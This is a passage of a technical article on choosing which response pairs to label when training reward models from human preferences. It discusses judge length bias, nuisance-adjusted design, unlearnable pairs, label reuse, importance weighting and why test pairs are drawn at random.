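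With real comparisons of five leading models, adaptive and uniform selection performed equally well, and both predicted preferences little better than chance. When every pair looks like a tie, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is about the same for all of them, so the adaptive rule selects pairs essentially at random. On a policy with very similar outputs, it would therefore lose both its advantage over uniform selection and its selection bias. Rules that also favor large feature differences would keep both.

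### Designing around a biased judge

Du and colleagues propose *nuisance-adjusted optimal design*, which chooses pairs that make the judge's bias easy to separate from people's preferences. Statisticians call such a bias a *nuisance* because they have to estimate it but have no interest in it. People choose according to the reward gap $\theta^\top\Delta$, while the judge's log odds are $\theta^\top\Delta+a^\top W$, where $W$ describes how the pair differs in features that sway the judge, such as length, and $a$ is the strength of the bias. A set of trusted human labels helps separate $\theta$ from $a$.

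Let $A$ be the information about the reward weights if the bias were known, $D$ the information about the bias, and $C$ their overlap. Once the developer has to estimate both, the information left about the reward weights is

$$\mathcal I_{\text{eff}}=A-CD^{-1}C^\top.$$

If the length difference in the example is 1 in every pair, $A$ and $D$ are both 0.25. Across random pairs, the more formal response is longer half the time, so $C$ is 0 and no information is lost. With the 80–20 selection, $C$ is 0.15 and 0.16 of the 0.25 remains, or 64%. If the more formal response were always longer, no information would remain, because the judge's labels would determine only the sum of the weight on formality and the bias towards length.

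The overlap also determines how much of the bias enters a fit that doesn't model it. Here, an overlap of 0.15 times a bias of 0.2 gives the same 0.03 as before. Reducing the overlap therefore helps whether or not the developer models the bias.

The team compared selection rules on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with labels from 17 judges. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The matched design fits the reward with the same joint model but selects pairs without accounting for the overlap.

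| Selection rule | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the new labels) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjusted design had 29.1% lower proxy regret than the matched design and 18.9% lower than D-optimal selection. It beat the matched design in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. Even with biased judges, D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes left the reward model worse than it was before the new labels.

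The regret is a proxy because it is measured against a reward fitted to other human labels. Nobody trained a language model on the results or asked people to judge its responses, and no policy's outputs converged.

The adjustment also needs a good description of the judge's bias. The team learned one from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which do not count towards the budgets. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, the adjusted design did worse than the matched one when there were few earlier comparisons, about as well when there were as many as new labels, and better when there were twice as many. The Chatbot Arena experiment had at least eight times as many earlier comparisons as new labels, so a developer starting with none could not expect the 29% improvement. If the trusted labellers also favour longer answers, the method treats that bias as a genuine preference.

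### Pairs that stay unpredictable

Some pairs remain hard to predict no matter how many labels a developer collects. The prompt may be ambiguous, or the comparison may require expertise that the labellers lack. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) calls groups of such examples *collective outliers* and lists labelling errors as another cause. A rule that favours uncertain pairs will tend to select such examples.

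The clearest measurements come from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) found that hard-to-learn examples made up 25% to 30% of the pool and that selection rules tended to pick them. Removing half of the pool, mostly these examples, made the rules two to three times as sample-efficient, and they then outperformed random selection.

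*Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* examined the same explanation on a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, after every selection rule had performed poorly. Removing the hard examples changed random selection's scores by less than one point on each of four test sets, so including them had done random selection little harm. However, the diagnostic works by observing how a model learns from labelled examples, so it can explain a failure afterwards but cannot be used to clean an unlabelled pool.

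Suppose, for example, that a tenth of all pairs are permanent coin flips, meaning that people will always be equally likely to prefer either response, and that the reward model predicts the rest with 88% confidence. A rule that samples in proportion to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ then uses 21% of its labels on the coin flips, and needs about 14% more labels than random selection to collect the same number of useful ones. A rule that always takes the least predictable pair could use all its labels on coin flips. Rules based on disagreement among networks should be less prone to this, because the networks can all predict even odds for such a pair.

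If the policy narrows until the reward model is only 60% confident on the other pairs, the coin flips' share of the labels falls back to about 10%. Almost every pair then looks like a coin flip to the reward model, so the rule stops favoring the actual coin flips but also stops finding the useful pairs.

None of the studies cited here repeated the removal experiment on human comparisons of language-model responses. Unlearnable pairs could explain the poor result for uncertain outcomes in the Chatbot Arena experiment and the finding by Gao and colleagues that training on the hardest pairs lowers performance, but neither result shows that they were the cause.

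### Labels that outlive the model

Because human labels are expensive, developers reuse them, often with a model that did not help select them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) used three kinds of text classifier to select training examples, then trained each kind on its own selections and on those of the others. Across four classification datasets, the selected examples beat a random sample of the same size in 60.9% of cases when the same kind of model was used for selection and training, and in 37.5% of cases when the kinds differed.

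Across the published accuracies for uncertainty sampling, training on selected data raised accuracy by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points for the model that selected the data and lowered it by about 0.3 points for a different model. Some losses were much larger. On customer reviews, a convolutional network scored 74.1% after training on random examples and 65.2% after training on examples that a committee of recurrent networks had chosen. Results were better for tagging names in text. In one comparison, a model improved by 1.5 points with data it had selected itself and by 1.1 points with data another model had selected.

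Those classifiers are old and differ more from one another than two successive language models would. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) tested pretrained transformers, the family that includes current language models, and found that transfer between them is generally reasonable but fails in some cases. Transfer works better when both models would pick the examples in a similar order. A developer who plans to change the base model could therefore first have both models rank a sample of pairs and check how closely the rankings agree.

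Preference labels can also transfer badly between uses. The DeltaQwen pairs, for example, worked well for training policies but not reward models. A successor model will write different responses, so any gaps in what the original pairs cover will affect it too.

### Weights, balance and random pairs

The usual correction for selection bias weights each label by the pair's chance of being selected under random sampling divided by its chance under the selection rule. In the formality example, the two kinds of pair get weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted errors cancel again, but uneven weights make the estimate noisier.

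The table compares remedies for that example with 10,000 labels. It treats all the pairs as equally informative, so it leaves out whatever the developer hoped to gain by selecting among them.

| How the developer handles the 80–20 selection | Error left | Precision, as a number of random labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.030 | 10,000 |
| Replace 20% of the pairs with random ones | 0.024 | 10,000 |
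| Weight the labels | 0 | 6,400 |
| Replace 20% and weight the labels | 0 | 7,700 |
| Estimate the length bias jointly | 0 | 6,400 |
| Select both kinds of pair equally | 0 | 10,000 |

On its own, making a fifth of the pairs random reduces the bias from selection by only a fifth. Weighting removes all of the bias, and for a single weight it reduces the total error once there are more than about 160 labels. With fewer labels, weighting adds more error through noise than it removes by correcting the bias.

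Weighting requires every pair to have some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-scoring pair gives the others no chance, and no weight can make up for pairs that never appear. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a fixed probability and following the rule the rest of the time. If 20% of the choices are random, every pair keeps at least 20% of the chance it would have under random sampling, so no weight can exceed 5.

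Even with weights limited to 5, weighting can lose most of the precision. When a rule picks one pair out of 120 candidates, the pair it selects gets a weight of about 0.01, while nearly all the randomly chosen pairs get a weight of 5. The selected pairs make up 80% of the data but barely affect the weighted fit, so 10,000 labels give about as much precision as 2,000 random ones. A gentler rule loses much less. If half of the candidates were three times as likely to be chosen as the other half, weighting would preserve 75% of the precision.

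The simple weights suit a scheme that draws new candidates for every prompt. In a fixed pool, each labelled example leaves the pool and changes the chance of selecting each remaining one, so Farquhar and colleagues derive weights that also depend on when the developer selected each example. In their experiments, these weights improved linear regression. For neural networks that classified images, the weights removed the bias in the estimated error, but the trained networks performed about the same or slightly worse.

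Their explanation is that two biases had been cancelling each other out. A flexible network overfits its training examples, so it underestimates its own error, while the selected examples are unusually hard and make the error look larger. Weighting the examples removes only the second bias. If this is right, weighting should help most when a developer fits a few hundred reward parameters on fixed features, and least when retraining a whole network on a few thousand labels. None of the studies cited here tested that prediction on a language model's reward model.

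Keeping the selection balanced avoids the noise that weights add. In Du and colleagues' formula, selection bias is at most the largest labelling error multiplied by the average of $|\omega-1|$ times the size of the feature difference. A developer who does not trust the model can therefore limit $\omega$ directly. If no kind of pair could exceed 1.2 times its natural share, the 80–20 split would become 60–40 and the error would fall from 0.03 to 0.01. This works only for traits that the developer thinks to balance, such as length or type of prompt, while random pairs protect against traits that nobody thought of.

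### Why the test pairs have to be random

A test set of selected pairs can hide the damage completely. In the formality example, the more formal response wins 53% of the selected pairs and the reward model predicts 53%, so the test shows no error. On random pairs, the more formal response wins only half the time, so the prediction is 3 points too high. The developer would detect an error of that size about three times in four with 2,000 random test pairs, but would usually miss it with 200.

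The test pairs should come from the current policy, since a random sample of last month's responses doesn't represent today's. People should label at least some of the pairs, because if the reward model includes length, it will learn the judge's preference for longer answers, and a test set labelled by the same judge won't reveal that bias.

Lowell and colleagues point out that a developer cannot tell whether selection has beaten random sampling without labeling a fairly large random sample, which undermines the purpose of selection. Success early in a project also does not guarantee success later. Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial solution, because their weights work well for evaluation even where they harm training. A developer can select informative test pairs and weight the results to correct for the selection, which would otherwise make the model's error look too large.

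Random test pairs from a narrow policy also do little to distinguish good reward models from bad ones. When people split 55–45, a perfect reward model predicts 55% of their choices, and one that gets every pair backwards still predicts 45%. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, random selection had nearly two and a half times the proxy regret of the adjusted design, yet accuracy in predicting human choices differed by only 0.05 percentage points. A developer who checks only that accuracy could miss most of the difference. Having people compare responses from policies trained with each design would be a more direct test, but the developer would have to train a second policy on randomly chosen pairs.
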